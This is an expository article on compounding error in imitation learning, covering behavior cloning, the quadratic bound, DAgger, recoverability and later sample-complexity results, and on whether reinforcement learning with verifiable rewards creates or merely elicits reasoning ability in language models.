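# Compounding error in imitation learning, and whether reinforcement learning adds ability to language models or only elicits it

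## Training by imitation and training by reward

Imitation learning trains a computer system to perform a task by copying recorded examples of somebody performing it. Reinforcement learning (RL) scores the system's own attempts and makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use both, usually imitation first and then RL.

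A system trained by imitation can drift into situations that its examples never showed, where one mistake makes the next more likely. Researchers in robotics and learning theory have worked on this problem since the late 1980s. RL lets a system practice in the situations it actually reaches, but a reward can only strengthen behavior that the system already produces occasionally. This limitation underlies a newer dispute about whether RL gives language models new reasoning ability or makes something they could already do more reliable.

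### States, actions and policies

Both lines of research use the same terms. A *state* is everything a decision may depend on at a given moment, and an *action* is what the system does next. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *horizon*, written H, is the number of steps in the task. The *expert* is the policy that produced the examples.

For example, when a car learns to steer from a human driver, the state is the current camera image, the action is a steering angle, and the expert is the driver. At ten steering decisions a second, a ten-minute trip has a horizon of 6,000 decisions.

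Now take a language model with the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" The state is the prompt plus everything written so far. The action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the expert is whoever wrote the worked solutions in the training data. The language model itself is the policy. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey, write the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x as a product of such single decisions:

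$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here T is the length of the response and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token t. A car's next state depends on the road, the tires and other drivers, but in text the next state is always the old text with the chosen token added. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) states this explicitly, with H as the maximum number of tokens. A wrong token therefore stays in the state for the rest of the response, whereas a car can return to the middle of the lane and leave no trace of its error.

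Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π collects on average over the H steps. The learner's loss is the expert's J minus the learner's. In imitation, the learner observes the expert's actions but never the reward. The expert need not be good, and a learner that perfectly copies a mediocre driver has zero loss.

### Copying, and what the copies leave out

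*Behavior cloning*, the simplest form of imitation, trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each state the expert visited. Training usually minimizes the sum of −log π(action | state) over all the recorded steps, which raises the probability the policy gives to the expert's actions.

Pretraining, the first and general stage of building a language model, minimizes this sum. The text of a document up to any point is a state, and the next token is the action. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the training corpus as expert demonstrations of human behavior. The result is a *base model*, a model trained only to predict text. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) then continues with the same loss on a narrower collection of prompts paired with example responses that people or stronger models wrote. The word "expert" fits SFT better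 than pretraining, because an SFT dataset can come close to the work of one author with one aim, while a policy trained on a web corpus blends millions of authors with different aims and abilities.

In both stages, the states come from the expert. Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University ran into the resulting problem with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van from camera images. The paper *ALVINN* describes a first version that learned from 1,200 simulated road images and drove a 400-meter path through woods at half a meter per second. Pomerleau wanted to train the network on real human driving instead, but warned that it would need examples of returning to the center of the road after a mistake as well as examples of good driving.

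By 1991 the network could learn from about five minutes of human driving. Pomerleau explained in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recording doesn't show the network how to recover when it strays, as it eventually will. His software therefore shifted each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimeters, and corrected the steering direction for each shifted copy. This worked at speeds up to the van's limit of 20 miles per hour because simple geometry gives the right steering for a displaced car. The same method can't be used for a proof that has gone partly wrong, because no such formula gives the right continuation.

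The same gap appears in the arithmetic example. Suppose every demonstration runs 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408. A model that writes 17 × 4 = 78 is now in a state that no demonstration contains, and the continuation most like its training data is to add 340 and 78. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a cascade, in which an error early in a text makes the predictions after it worse. (Human writing does contain some slips followed by corrections, so a model trained on the web is slightly better prepared than Pomerleau's network was.) *Compounding error* means that total loss grows faster than in proportion to the horizon H, because early mistakes lead to states where later mistakes are more likely or add more loss. The classic bound allows total loss to grow with the square of H.

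### One pass of reinforcement learning

The dispute about reasoning centers on one form of RL for language models, *RL with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models after pretraining. In RLVR, a program determines the reward by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the model's code against unit tests. *Tulu 3* used roughly 30,000 prompts with rewards that a program could check, including school mathematics, competition mathematics and instructions with testable constraints.

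In one pass, as *ReSyn* (2026) describes it, the training program draws a question and samples several responses from the current model. The checker gives each response 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The program then updates the model's parameters to raise the probability of the correct responses and lower that of the incorrect ones. It repeats the cycle with other questions and the updated model.

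How far should each probability move? The commonest answer is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), most RLVR systems use. GRPO compares each response with the others to the same question. If the G responses in a group earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage* of response i is

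$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Say the model answers "What is 17 × 24?" eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response receives the advantage of the whole response. The update pushes up the tokens of the two correct responses, hard, and pushes down the tokens of the six wrong ones more gently. Had the model got the sum right only once in eight, the lone success would have received a still larger push, about +2.65.

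GRPO limits how much the model changes in two ways. It clips the update, so that moving a token's probability far in a single step brings no further gain. It also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a reference copy of itself, usually the model from before RL. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization), which the Tulu 3 team used, has similar limits but trains a second network to estimate how well a response is likely to score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation. But it needs more samples, because it judges each response against others to the same prompt, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt. In the first trial of GRPO, the DeepSeekMath team drew 64 samples per prompt and used a learned scoring model for rewards. Their 7-billion-parameter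 model went from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. RLVR keeps the algorithm but replaces the scoring model with a checker.

When all the responses in a group are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Because one number covers the whole response, the model that wrote 17 × 4 = 78 receives the same penalty on that line as on the correct line before it. Training needs many samples to isolate the step that was wrong.

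### Who produces the states

Imitation and RL differ in where their training states come from and in what signal they apply in those states. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) sorts training methods by these two properties. A similar table in *On-Policy Distillation*, a report by the AI company Thinking Machines, also includes how dense the feedback is. DAgger and on-policy distillation fall between imitation and RL. DAgger runs the learner, collects the expert's action in each state the learner reached, and retrains the learner on the old and new data together. On-policy distillation applies this idea to language models. A student model writes a response, and a stronger teacher model supplies its own probabilities for each token.

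| Method | Who produces the training states | What feedback the learner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning (pretraining, SFT) | The expert | The expert's action at every step |
| DAgger | The learner | The expert's action at every step |
| On-policy distillation | The learner | The teacher's token probabilities at every step |
| RL | The learner | A reward, often only one per attempt |

Training on states that the learner produced is called *on-policy* training, and the last three rows are examples. Thinking Machines compares the options to learning chess. RL is like playing games and being told only who won. Copying is like watching a grandmaster, whose positions a beginner will rarely reach. On-policy distillation is like having a strong player grade each of the beginner's moves.

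Dense feedback can take much less computation. Thinking Machines quotes figures from the team behind Qwen3, a family of Chinese open models. A model that initially scored 55.0% on a 2024 mathematics competition reached 67.6% after RL that took 17,920 hours of processor time, and 74.4% after on-policy distillation that took 1,800. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) reports that the developers of MiMo and GLM-5 have since adopted on-policy distillation too. But the method needs a teacher that can already do the task, so it doesn't explain how the teacher gained that ability.

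Nie also tried to isolate the effect of the states. Aggressive SFT lowered a small model's score on grade-school word problems from 44.8% to 42.0%. Nie then used this damaged model as a teacher. A student trained only on the teacher's short continuations of the student's own texts reached 46.6%, outperforming the teacher. This fits the view that a student can learn from a teacher's advice without picking up the teacher's tendency to get into states where it makes mistakes. The result is suggestive at most, because it comes from one 0.6-billion-parameter model on one mathematics dataset, and a variant with feedback on single tokens collapsed to 4.0%.

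### Elicitation and creation

To ask whether RL adds ability, researchers need a measure of what a model could do beforehand. The usual one is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If a single sample succeeds with probability p, then for independent samples

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

and a benchmark score averages this over its problems. Consider a problem that a base model solves once in a hundred tries. Its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@100 is about 63%. If RL lifts the single-try rate to 60%, a user who reads only the first answer gets a far better model. A user with a checker and the patience to draw a hundred samples could have had nearly the same result from the base model.

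That is *elicitation*, which means making a behavior more likely when the model could already produce it within a realistic number of samples. *Creation* means enabling the model to produce a behavior within a realistic number of samples when it could not before. If the base model had solved the problem once in a million tries, its pass@100 would have been about 0.01%, and the same rise to 60% would count as creation.

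*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) draws the line between elicitation and creation at what a model can reach with finite sampling and search. Li and Liu point out that a language model gives some probability, however tiny, to a vast range of token sequences, so asking whether it could *ever* produce a given proof doesn't distinguish the two. Where the line falls depends on the budget, so a gain that looks like creation at a hundred samples may look like elicitation at a million. Li and Liu also warn against equating SFT with elicitation and RL with creation. SFT on a stronger model's writings can add behavior that the learner would practically never have produced, while RL with a strong penalty for leaving the reference model may only change the probabilities of behaviors the model already had.

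Two questions follow. The first is how fast the loss from imitation grows with the horizon, and under what conditions. The second is how much of the improvement RL brings to a language model comes from eliciting existing ability and how much from creating new ability. The questions are linked because in RL the learner generates the states it trains on, which addresses drift. If the model writes 17 × 4 = 78 during training, the checker scores the response containing that error, and a response that goes on to correct it earns a reward that the others in its group do not.

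Training by reward can reinforce only the correct responses that a model samples. With 64 samples per question, a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries will produce at least one correct response in nearly half its groups of samples. If it succeeds once in a million tries, only about one group in 16,000 will contain a correct response. This limit can change during training because each update alters the policy and therefore what it samples next, so success on easier problems may bring harder ones within reach. The dispute over whether RL creates ability or only elicits it centers on how often this happens in practice. As early as 2024, DeepSeekMath reported that RL improved performance but left pass@k unchanged.

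## The quadratic error bound and the DAgger algorithm

A learner that almost always agrees with its expert can still do far worse than the expert over a long task. Ross and Bagnell (2010) bound this gap in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. They give each step a cost between 0 and 1 instead of a reward, and define the learner's loss as its total cost minus the expert's.

Let ε be the learner's error rate, meaning the probability that it picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. Behavior cloning tries to make this number small, and a test on held-out demonstrations measures it. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, the bound is

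$$\text{loss} \le H^2 \varepsilon$$

In ordinary prediction problems, H independent predictions with error rate ε contain Hε errors on average. The quadratic bound has an extra factor of H because each action affects later states.

### Where each factor of H comes from

Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the error rate at step t, so that ε is the average of $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_H$. The learner and the expert start in the same state. While the learner has matched the expert at every step, it is in a state that the expert would also have reached, so the error rate from the demonstrations still applies. The probability that the learner makes its first error at step t is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$.

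After that error the learner may be in a state that no demonstration contains, and ε gives no information about its behavior there. In the worst case it pays 1 at step t and at every step that remains, which makes H − t + 1 in all, while the expert would have paid nothing. Adding up over the possible times of the first error gives

$$\text{loss} \le \sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon_t \,(H - t + 1) \le H \sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon_t = H \cdot H\varepsilon = H^2\varepsilon$$

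So one factor of H counts the opportunities to make a first error, and the other counts the steps that one error can spoil. At the same time, Syed and Schapire reached the same result in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* with a shorter argument: the probability that a run contains any disagreement is at most Hε, and no run can lose more than H.

Their paper also covers experts who vary their actions, as human drivers do. A learner that always takes the same action in a given state can't match such an expert exactly. The general guarantee weakens to $2H^2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is much larger when ε is small.

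### A task of 100 steps

Take H = 100 and ε = 0.001, so that the learner agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time, and suppose the error rate is the same at every step. If recovery is impossible, the expected loss is a sum that Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, use to explain the bound. Each term is the probability that the first error comes at step t, multiplied by the number of steps it ruins:

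$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} 0.001 \times 0.999^{\,t-1} \times (101 - t) \approx 4.9$$

Only about 9.5% of runs contain an error, but those runs lose about 51 steps on average. The bound for this task is 10, roughly double the true expected loss, because the last step of the derivation treats every error as if it happened at the start of the run. If the learner instead loses only one step per error and then continues normally, the expected loss is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The same error rate can therefore produce expected losses that differ by a factor of nearly 50, depending on how an error affects the rest of the run.

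Most real tasks lie between these extremes. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, suggests replacing H in such analyses with an effective horizon, which reflects how long the effects of one mistake can last. If each error in the example spoils ten steps, the expected loss is about 1.

| Horizon H (ε = 0.001) | Each error costs 1 step | Each error costs 10 steps | No recovery | Bound H²ε |
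|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | about 1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | about 2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | about 10 | 368 | 1,000 |

When the learner cannot recover from a mistake, doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the loss. At H = 1,000 the bound is useless, since no learner can lose more than 1,000 in 1,000 steps. A developer would have to cut the error rate a hundredfold to hold the bound at 10 while the task grows ten times longer.

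The quadratic bound also assumes that the learner can lose reward at every step. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) adapts Ross and Bagnell's proof to tasks that either succeed or fail, where the learner can lose reward only once, at the end, and gets a bound of Hε. Solving a math problem is such a task if a checker marks the answer right or wrong. With ε = 0.001 and a 100-step solution, the model's failure rate is then at most 10 percentage points higher than the expert's, however many mistakes follow the first.

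### Three states are enough to reach the bound

A proof that uses only the error rate cannot improve on H²ε in general. *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024), a set of Harvard lecture slides, describes a small decision process that nearly reaches the bound. It has a start state, a good state with a reward of 1 per step, and a bad state with no reward. The expert moves from the start state to the good state and stays there, for a total reward of H − 1.

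Suppose the learner takes the wrong action in the start state with probability Hε, always acts correctly in the good state, and always acts wrongly in the bad one. The expert spends only one step in H in the start state, so the learner's average error rate on the expert's states is Hε ÷ H = ε. Its mistakes in the bad state don't count toward ε because the expert never goes there. With probability Hε, the learner enters the bad state and earns nothing for the whole run, so its expected loss is Hε(H − 1). With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the learner takes the wrong first action in one run in ten and loses 99 in that run, for an expected loss of 9.9 against a bound of 10.

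An older example, closer to language modeling, is a 2006 result by Kääriäinen, cited in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). It concerns a learner that predicts a sequence one item at a time and is trained with the correct previous item as input, but in use receives its own previous prediction instead. When the training error rate is 0.001, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes over 100 items, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent.

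These examples show how badly a policy with a given error rate can perform, not how badly a policy learned by behavior cloning will perform. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that on Ross and Bagnell's example, behavior cloning reaches zero loss after a single demonstration. The expert does the same thing every time, so one run shows the learner everything it needs.

### Training on the learner's own mistakes

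The derivation no longer holds after the first error because the learner has no training data for the states that follow. Ross and Bagnell therefore proposed two algorithms for collecting data in those states.

Forward training builds a separate policy for each step. The first policy learns from the expert's opening action. To train the second, the learner takes the first step using the first policy, and the expert's next action becomes the training data. Later policies are trained the same way. Each policy therefore trains on exactly the kind of states it will meet, including those that earlier policies' mistakes lead to. The drawback is that the ten-minute drive with 6,000 steering decisions would need 6,000 policies, trained one after another.

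Their other algorithm, SMILe, starts with the expert in control and gradually shifts control to a random mixture of learned policies. This works for long tasks, but some policies in the mixture are worse than others, and the resulting controller can be unstable.

Ross and colleagues wanted a single policy that doesn't act at random. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

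1. Start with an empty dataset and any initial policy.
2. In round i, run a mixture of expert and learner. At each step the expert controls the action with probability $\beta_i$, and the learner controls it otherwise.
3. Record every state that the run visits, paired with the action the expert would take there, whoever was in control.
4. Add these pairs to all the data from earlier rounds, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
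5. After N rounds, keep the policy that does best on a validation test.

Usually $\beta_1 = 1$, which makes the first round plain behavior cloning. The expert's share of control then either drops to zero immediately or shrinks by a constant factor each round. The mixing is optional, but it helps early on, when a poor learner would otherwise fill the dataset with states that a better learner will never visit.

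In the driving case, the learner steers and the human says how they would have steered. If the car drifts toward the edge of the road, the dataset gains pictures of the road's edge, each with the steering angle that would bring the car back. Unlike Pomerleau's shifted images, these pictures come from the learner's own errors and need no geometric formula. Keeping the old data stops the new policy from forgetting how to drive in the middle of the lane.

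### The link to no-regret learning

Training on the learner's own states is circular. Each retraining changes the policy, which changes the states it reaches, so the policy always faces slightly different states from those it trained on. It isn't obvious that this process converges.

Ross and colleagues handled this by treating the rounds as a problem in *online learning*. In each round, an algorithm chooses a policy, then receives a loss function and incurs that policy's loss. The loss functions can change arbitrarily between rounds, even adversarially. The algorithm's *regret* is its average loss minus the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. A *no-regret* algorithm has regret that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

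In DAgger, the loss function for round i, written $\ell_i$, gives the error rate of any policy on the states visited in round i. Training on all the data so far means choosing the policy with the lowest total loss over past rounds. Online learning theorists call this rule Follow-the-Leader, and they had already proved that it has no regret when the loss functions are strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped. Leaving aside the expert's share of control, which adds a term that fades away, it follows that

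$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\hat\pi_i) \le \varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$$

Here $\hat\pi_i$ is the learner's policy in round i, $\varepsilon_N$ is the average error of the best single policy on the states from all N rounds, and $\gamma_N$ is the regret.

Each term on the left is the error rate of a policy on the states it produced itself. If the average of these N error rates is at most $\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$, then at least one of them is too, so at least one policy in the sequence makes few errors on the states it visits. That policy is not necessarily the last one, so the algorithm ends with a validation test, although Bagnell reports that the last policy is usually good enough.

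DAgger's guarantee is strong only if $\varepsilon_N$ is small, and unlike the ε of behavior cloning, $\varepsilon_N$ covers the learner's states as well as the expert's. A simple driving policy may be able to imitate the expert in the middle of the road but not in all the odd positions the learner gets into, and in that case DAgger's guarantee is also weak. The theorem also assumes strong convexity, which holds for linear predictors with suitable losses but not for neural networks. So for the systems in use today, the theorem gives a reason to expect DAgger to work but doesn't guarantee it.

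### Recoverability

A policy with few errors on its own states can still have a high loss if each error is very expensive. The missing quantity is the *recoverability* of the task, which measures how much one wrong action costs if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Foster and colleagues define it as

$$\mu = \max_{x,\,a,\,h} \left( Q_h(x, \pi^\star(x)) - Q_h(x, a) \right)_+$$

where $Q_h(x, a)$ is the total reward expected from step h onward if the learner takes action a in state x and the expert, $\pi^\star$, does everything after that. The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. A small μ means that the expert can repair any single mistake cheaply.

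To get from errors to loss, Ross and colleagues imagine a run in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes the task. With t = 0 this is the expert's own run, and with t = H it is the learner's. Moving the handover back by one step lets the learner take one more action, in a state that the learner itself reached. If that action matches the expert's, the cost doesn't change. If it differs, the cost rises by at most μ. Summing over all H handover points gives a loss of at most μHε, where ε is now the error rate on the learner's own states. Combined with the no-regret argument, the bound for DAgger is

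$$\text{loss} \le \mu H \varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

after a number of rounds roughly proportional to μH. The last term is a constant that doesn't grow with the horizon.

For H = 100 and an error rate of 0.001, the main term is 0.1 if μ = 1 and 1 if μ = 10. If a single mistake can ruin the whole run, μ = 100 and the main term is 10, the same as the quadratic bound.

The arithmetic example from text has both kinds of error. After a model writes 17 × 4 = 78, a competent writer can still recover by adding a few tokens of correction, but no recovery is possible once the model has submitted 418 as its final answer.

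### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a person steered with a joystick, and a linear controller learned to map an image of the screen, shrunk to 25 × 19 pixels, to a steering angle. The controller set the angle five times a second. The track floats in space, so a kart that leaves it falls off. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labeled images.

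The controller that learned only from the expert's laps didn't improve with more data, because nearly all the laps looked alike and none showed how to recover. By Bagnell's account, it failed three or four times per lap. A linear predictor was adequate for the task, and its error on held-out demonstrations was close to its training error, so neither a weak model nor overfitting caused the failures. A developer who looked only at the held-out error would have had no warning of them. SMILe still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. At five decisions a second, 15 laps take about 50 minutes of human labeling. The theory requires far more rounds, on the order of a thousand for a lap of 1,000 steps.

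In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, while the learner saw only features of the screen. Each of 20 rounds added 5,000 data points. Plain cloning stopped improving early because the planner always jumped well before an obstacle. The demonstrations never showed what to do right up against one, and the cloned Mario often got stuck there. With DAgger, Mario traveled an average of 2,980 units per stage when the expert gave up control after the first round, and 3,030 when the expert's share of control halved each round. The better result was roughly 70% of a stage, since stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger also beat SMILe and every setting of SEARN, an older iterative method.

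The handwriting task was to read words one letter at a time, in a dataset of about 6,600 words. A classifier that looked at each letter separately got 82% of the characters right. Letting it also use the previous letter, with the correct one supplied during training, raised this to 83.6%. DAgger, which trained it on its own previous guesses, reached 85.5%, a much smaller gain than in the racing game. The previous letter is only a small part of the input, and a wrong guess doesn't change the image of the next letter, so one error makes the next only slightly more likely.

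Bagnell also describes a later drone that learned by the same method to fly between trees in a dense forest, nearly as well as a human pilot. Many of its remaining crashes happened when it dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. More labels from the pilot can't fix that, because the controller has no memory of what it saw a moment ago.

### What DAgger requires, and when it gains nothing

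DAgger needs an expert who can give the right action for each state the learner reaches. A planning program can do this easily. People find it harder than giving a demonstration, because they have to name the right action while the learner is in control. *How to Guide Your Learner* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is likely to make the labels worse, since a person who turns a steering wheel without effect gets no feedback from the car. It can also be dangerous if the learner is driving a real car. The paper's alternative lets the expert take over whenever the loss from the learner's action would exceed a set threshold. For language models, a stronger model can act as the expert, as in on-policy distillation and in versions of DAgger for language-model agents, but a recording of past human work can't provide labels for new states.

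For DAgger to improve on the quadratic bound, the task must also be recoverable. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) contrasts two small decision processes that look equally bad for behavior cloning. In LOOP, a mistake takes the learner to a state with no demonstrations, where it can keep making errors until the end. In CLIFF, a mistake drops the learner into a state it can never leave. DAgger helps in LOOP if the expert knows a way back, because the expert's labels will show it. In CLIFF, no label can help after the fall, so performance depends only on the error rate at the edge, which the ordinary demonstrations already cover. Since μ is close to H in CLIFF, DAgger's guarantee is no better than the quadratic one. Liu and colleagues note that safety-critical tasks often resemble CLIFF.

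Rajaraman and colleagues proved that for any learning algorithm, there is a task with |S| states on which the loss after N episodes is at least a constant times |S|H²/N, even if the learner can query the expert throughout every episode. Some states are so rare that the learner never meets them in training, so if it reaches one later, it doesn't know what the expert would do or where each action leads. Behavior cloning already achieves |S|H²/N up to a constant factor, so on the hardest tasks, querying the expert improves the loss by at most a constant factor. Foster and colleagues later showed that under certain conditions, behavior cloning matches DAgger's linear growth.

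Even on a recoverable task, DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert alike. Turning slightly early counts as much as turning into a wall, so a simple policy that can't match the expert everywhere may match it on minor decisions and fail on important ones. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) addressed this with a successor that uses the cost of each action. Instead of the expert's preferred action, the learner gets an estimate of the total cost still to come if the expert takes over after each choice. This brings the method closer to reinforcement learning, and it can take far more data and computation because it requires estimating the outcomes of actions the expert didn't recommend.

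## Later theorems on when errors compound

The bound H²ε takes the learner's error rate ε as given. In practice, ε depends on the number of demonstrations N, the set of policies the learner can choose from, and sometimes the horizon H itself. Since 2020, theorists have worked out how the loss depends on N and H together. Their results range from loss that doesn't grow with H to loss that grows exponentially.

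### Small problems with no generalization

Rajaraman and colleagues began with problems small enough to list every state. There are |S| states, the rules may change from step to step, and knowing the expert's action in one state at one step doesn't help predict its action in any other state or at any other step. Their quadratic rate, |S|H²/N, comes from counting the states that the demonstrations miss. At any step, the probability of arriving in such a state is at most about |S|/N. In the hardest case these probabilities add up, so the learner has made a mistake by step t with probability about |S|t/N, and after a mistake it loses a reward of 1 at every step. Summed over H steps, the expected loss is a constant times |S|H²/N. Querying the expert doesn't improve this rate.

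*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) proved that when the learner knows the dynamics, the best possible rate grows as H^{3/2} instead of H^2 in problems with three or more states. At H = 100, this reduces the factor from 10,000 to 1,000. The algorithm copies the expert where the demonstrations show what to do, and elsewhere uses the known dynamics to choose actions that bring its overall mix of states close to the expert's. A driver who knows how the car responds can plan a route back to the road, so one early mistake no longer spoils every later step. A language model always knows its dynamics but can't recover in this way, because it can't remove a wrong token from the text.

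In *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues also studied recoverable tasks, where one wrong action lowers the expected total reward by at most μ. They showed that a learner that can query the expert achieves a rate of μ|S|H/N on such tasks. A learner with only recordings still has a worst-case rate of |S|H²/N, even when μ is 1, because the recordings may not show how the expert recovers. This was the first proof that interactive methods such as DAgger can need fewer demonstrations than any method that learns from recordings alone.

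The paper also showed how a learner can avoid quadratic growth without querying the expert. Suppose the expert scores each action by a weighted sum of d features and takes the highest-scoring one. If the weights differ at every step, the loss from behavior cloning grows as dH²/N, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the weights stay the same throughout, an algorithm that learns from whole sequences achieves dH/N, because each demonstration supplies H examples of a single rule instead of one example of each of H rules.

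### The likelihood of a whole run

Foster, Block and Misra extended this idea in 2024 to any finite set Π of policies that contains the expert. Their learner minimizes the *logarithmic loss*, the sum of −log π(action | state) that pretraining and SFT also minimize. Over one demonstration, that sum is

$$-\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h) = -\log \prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi(a_h \mid s_h)$$

The product is the probability that the policy would choose every one of the demonstrated actions. The environment's contribution to the probability of the run is the same for all policies. Minimizing the logarithmic loss therefore selects the policy that makes the complete demonstrations most likely, and statisticians already had a theorem about how quickly such estimates converge. With probability at least 1 − δ,

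$$D^2 \le \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

where D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole runs. It is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they have no run in common. H does not appear on the right-hand side.

Now take an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, and let p be the probability that the learner departs from the expert at some point in a run. In that case D² is at least 1 − √(1 − p), which is at least p/2. A run without a departure loses nothing, and a run with one loses at most R, the largest total reward that a run can earn. So

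$$\text{loss} \le R\,p \le \frac{2R \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = H and the loss grows linearly with the horizon. If the whole task earns at most 1, as when a checker marks a solution right or wrong, the bound no longer includes the horizon.

Ross and Bagnell started from the average error per step and multiplied by H to bound the chance of any departure from the expert. Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly from the data. This gives a better result because longer demonstrations make a bad policy easier to detect. A policy that errs once in 1,000 steps departs from the expert in 9.5% of 100-step runs but in 63% of 1,000-step runs, so fewer long runs are needed to rule it out. The logarithmic loss uses this evidence well because it heavily penalizes a policy that gives almost no probability to even one demonstrated action, however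 well the policy predicts the rest. Foster and colleagues found that squared error and a simple count of mistakes scale worse with the horizon.

The size of Π depends on whether the steps share parameters. For example, a task might have 50 states, two actions, 100,000 demonstrations and a reward of up to 1 per step, with δ set to 1%. If one rule applies at every step, there are 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, and the bound on the loss is 0.08 at H = 100 and 0.16 at H = 200. If each step may have its own rule, there are 2⁵⁰ᴴ policies, and the bound is 6.9 at H = 100 and 27.7 at H = 200. The bound therefore grows linearly with H when the steps share a rule and quadratically when each may have its own, which agrees with the earlier results for small problems.

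Experts who vary their actions are harder to copy. The general bound is proportional to R√(log|Π|/N), so halving the loss takes four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many for experts who don't vary their actions. This is because a small difference in probability is harder to detect when outcomes vary more. For example, it takes a few hundred tosses to tell a coin that never lands heads from one that does so 1% of the time, but about a hundred times more to tell a 50% coin from a 51% coin. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) notes that this slower rate is unavoidable if the expert may be suboptimal.

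For small problems, Rajaraman and colleagues earlier proved a faster rate for such experts, |S|H² log(N)/N. But their rate holds on average over possible datasets, so datasets that happen to make the learner better than its expert offset those that make it worse.

### Continuous actions

All these results depend on the learner usually choosing exactly the expert's action. That is reasonable for tokens, but a predicted steering angle is never exactly right. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give the example of learning a function from n exact samples. The learner can predict new values to within about 1/n and still have no chance of matching any of them exactly. Its error rate ε is then 1, so the bound H²ε is useless.

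Simchowitz and colleagues proved that small numerical errors can compound even in exponentially stable systems, where the effect of any disturbance dies away at a steady rate, both under the expert's control and with no control at all. Their result assumes that the learner doesn't know the dynamics and that its policy is smooth, with either no randomness or the same randomness in every state. In the worst case, the loss in use is at least a constant times 1.05ᴴ times the achievable error on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 at H = 100 and 17,000 at H = 200.

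The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, whose demonstrations look identical. Near the resting point, the demonstrations move along a single line, and the learner has to copy the expert there. Small errors elsewhere push the learner sideways off the line, where it has no data. For one choice of settings, each step multiplies the sideways error by |1.5 + a| in the first system and by |a − 0.875| in the second, where a is how strongly the learner reacts to that error. Setting a to −1.5 removes the error in one step in the first system but more than doubles it at every step in the second. Even the best value of a for both systems increases the error by almost 19% per step in each, enough to turn a millimeter into about a meter in 40 steps. Doing nothing would be safe, since both systems return to rest on their own, but then the learner would no longer be copying the expert on the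 line.

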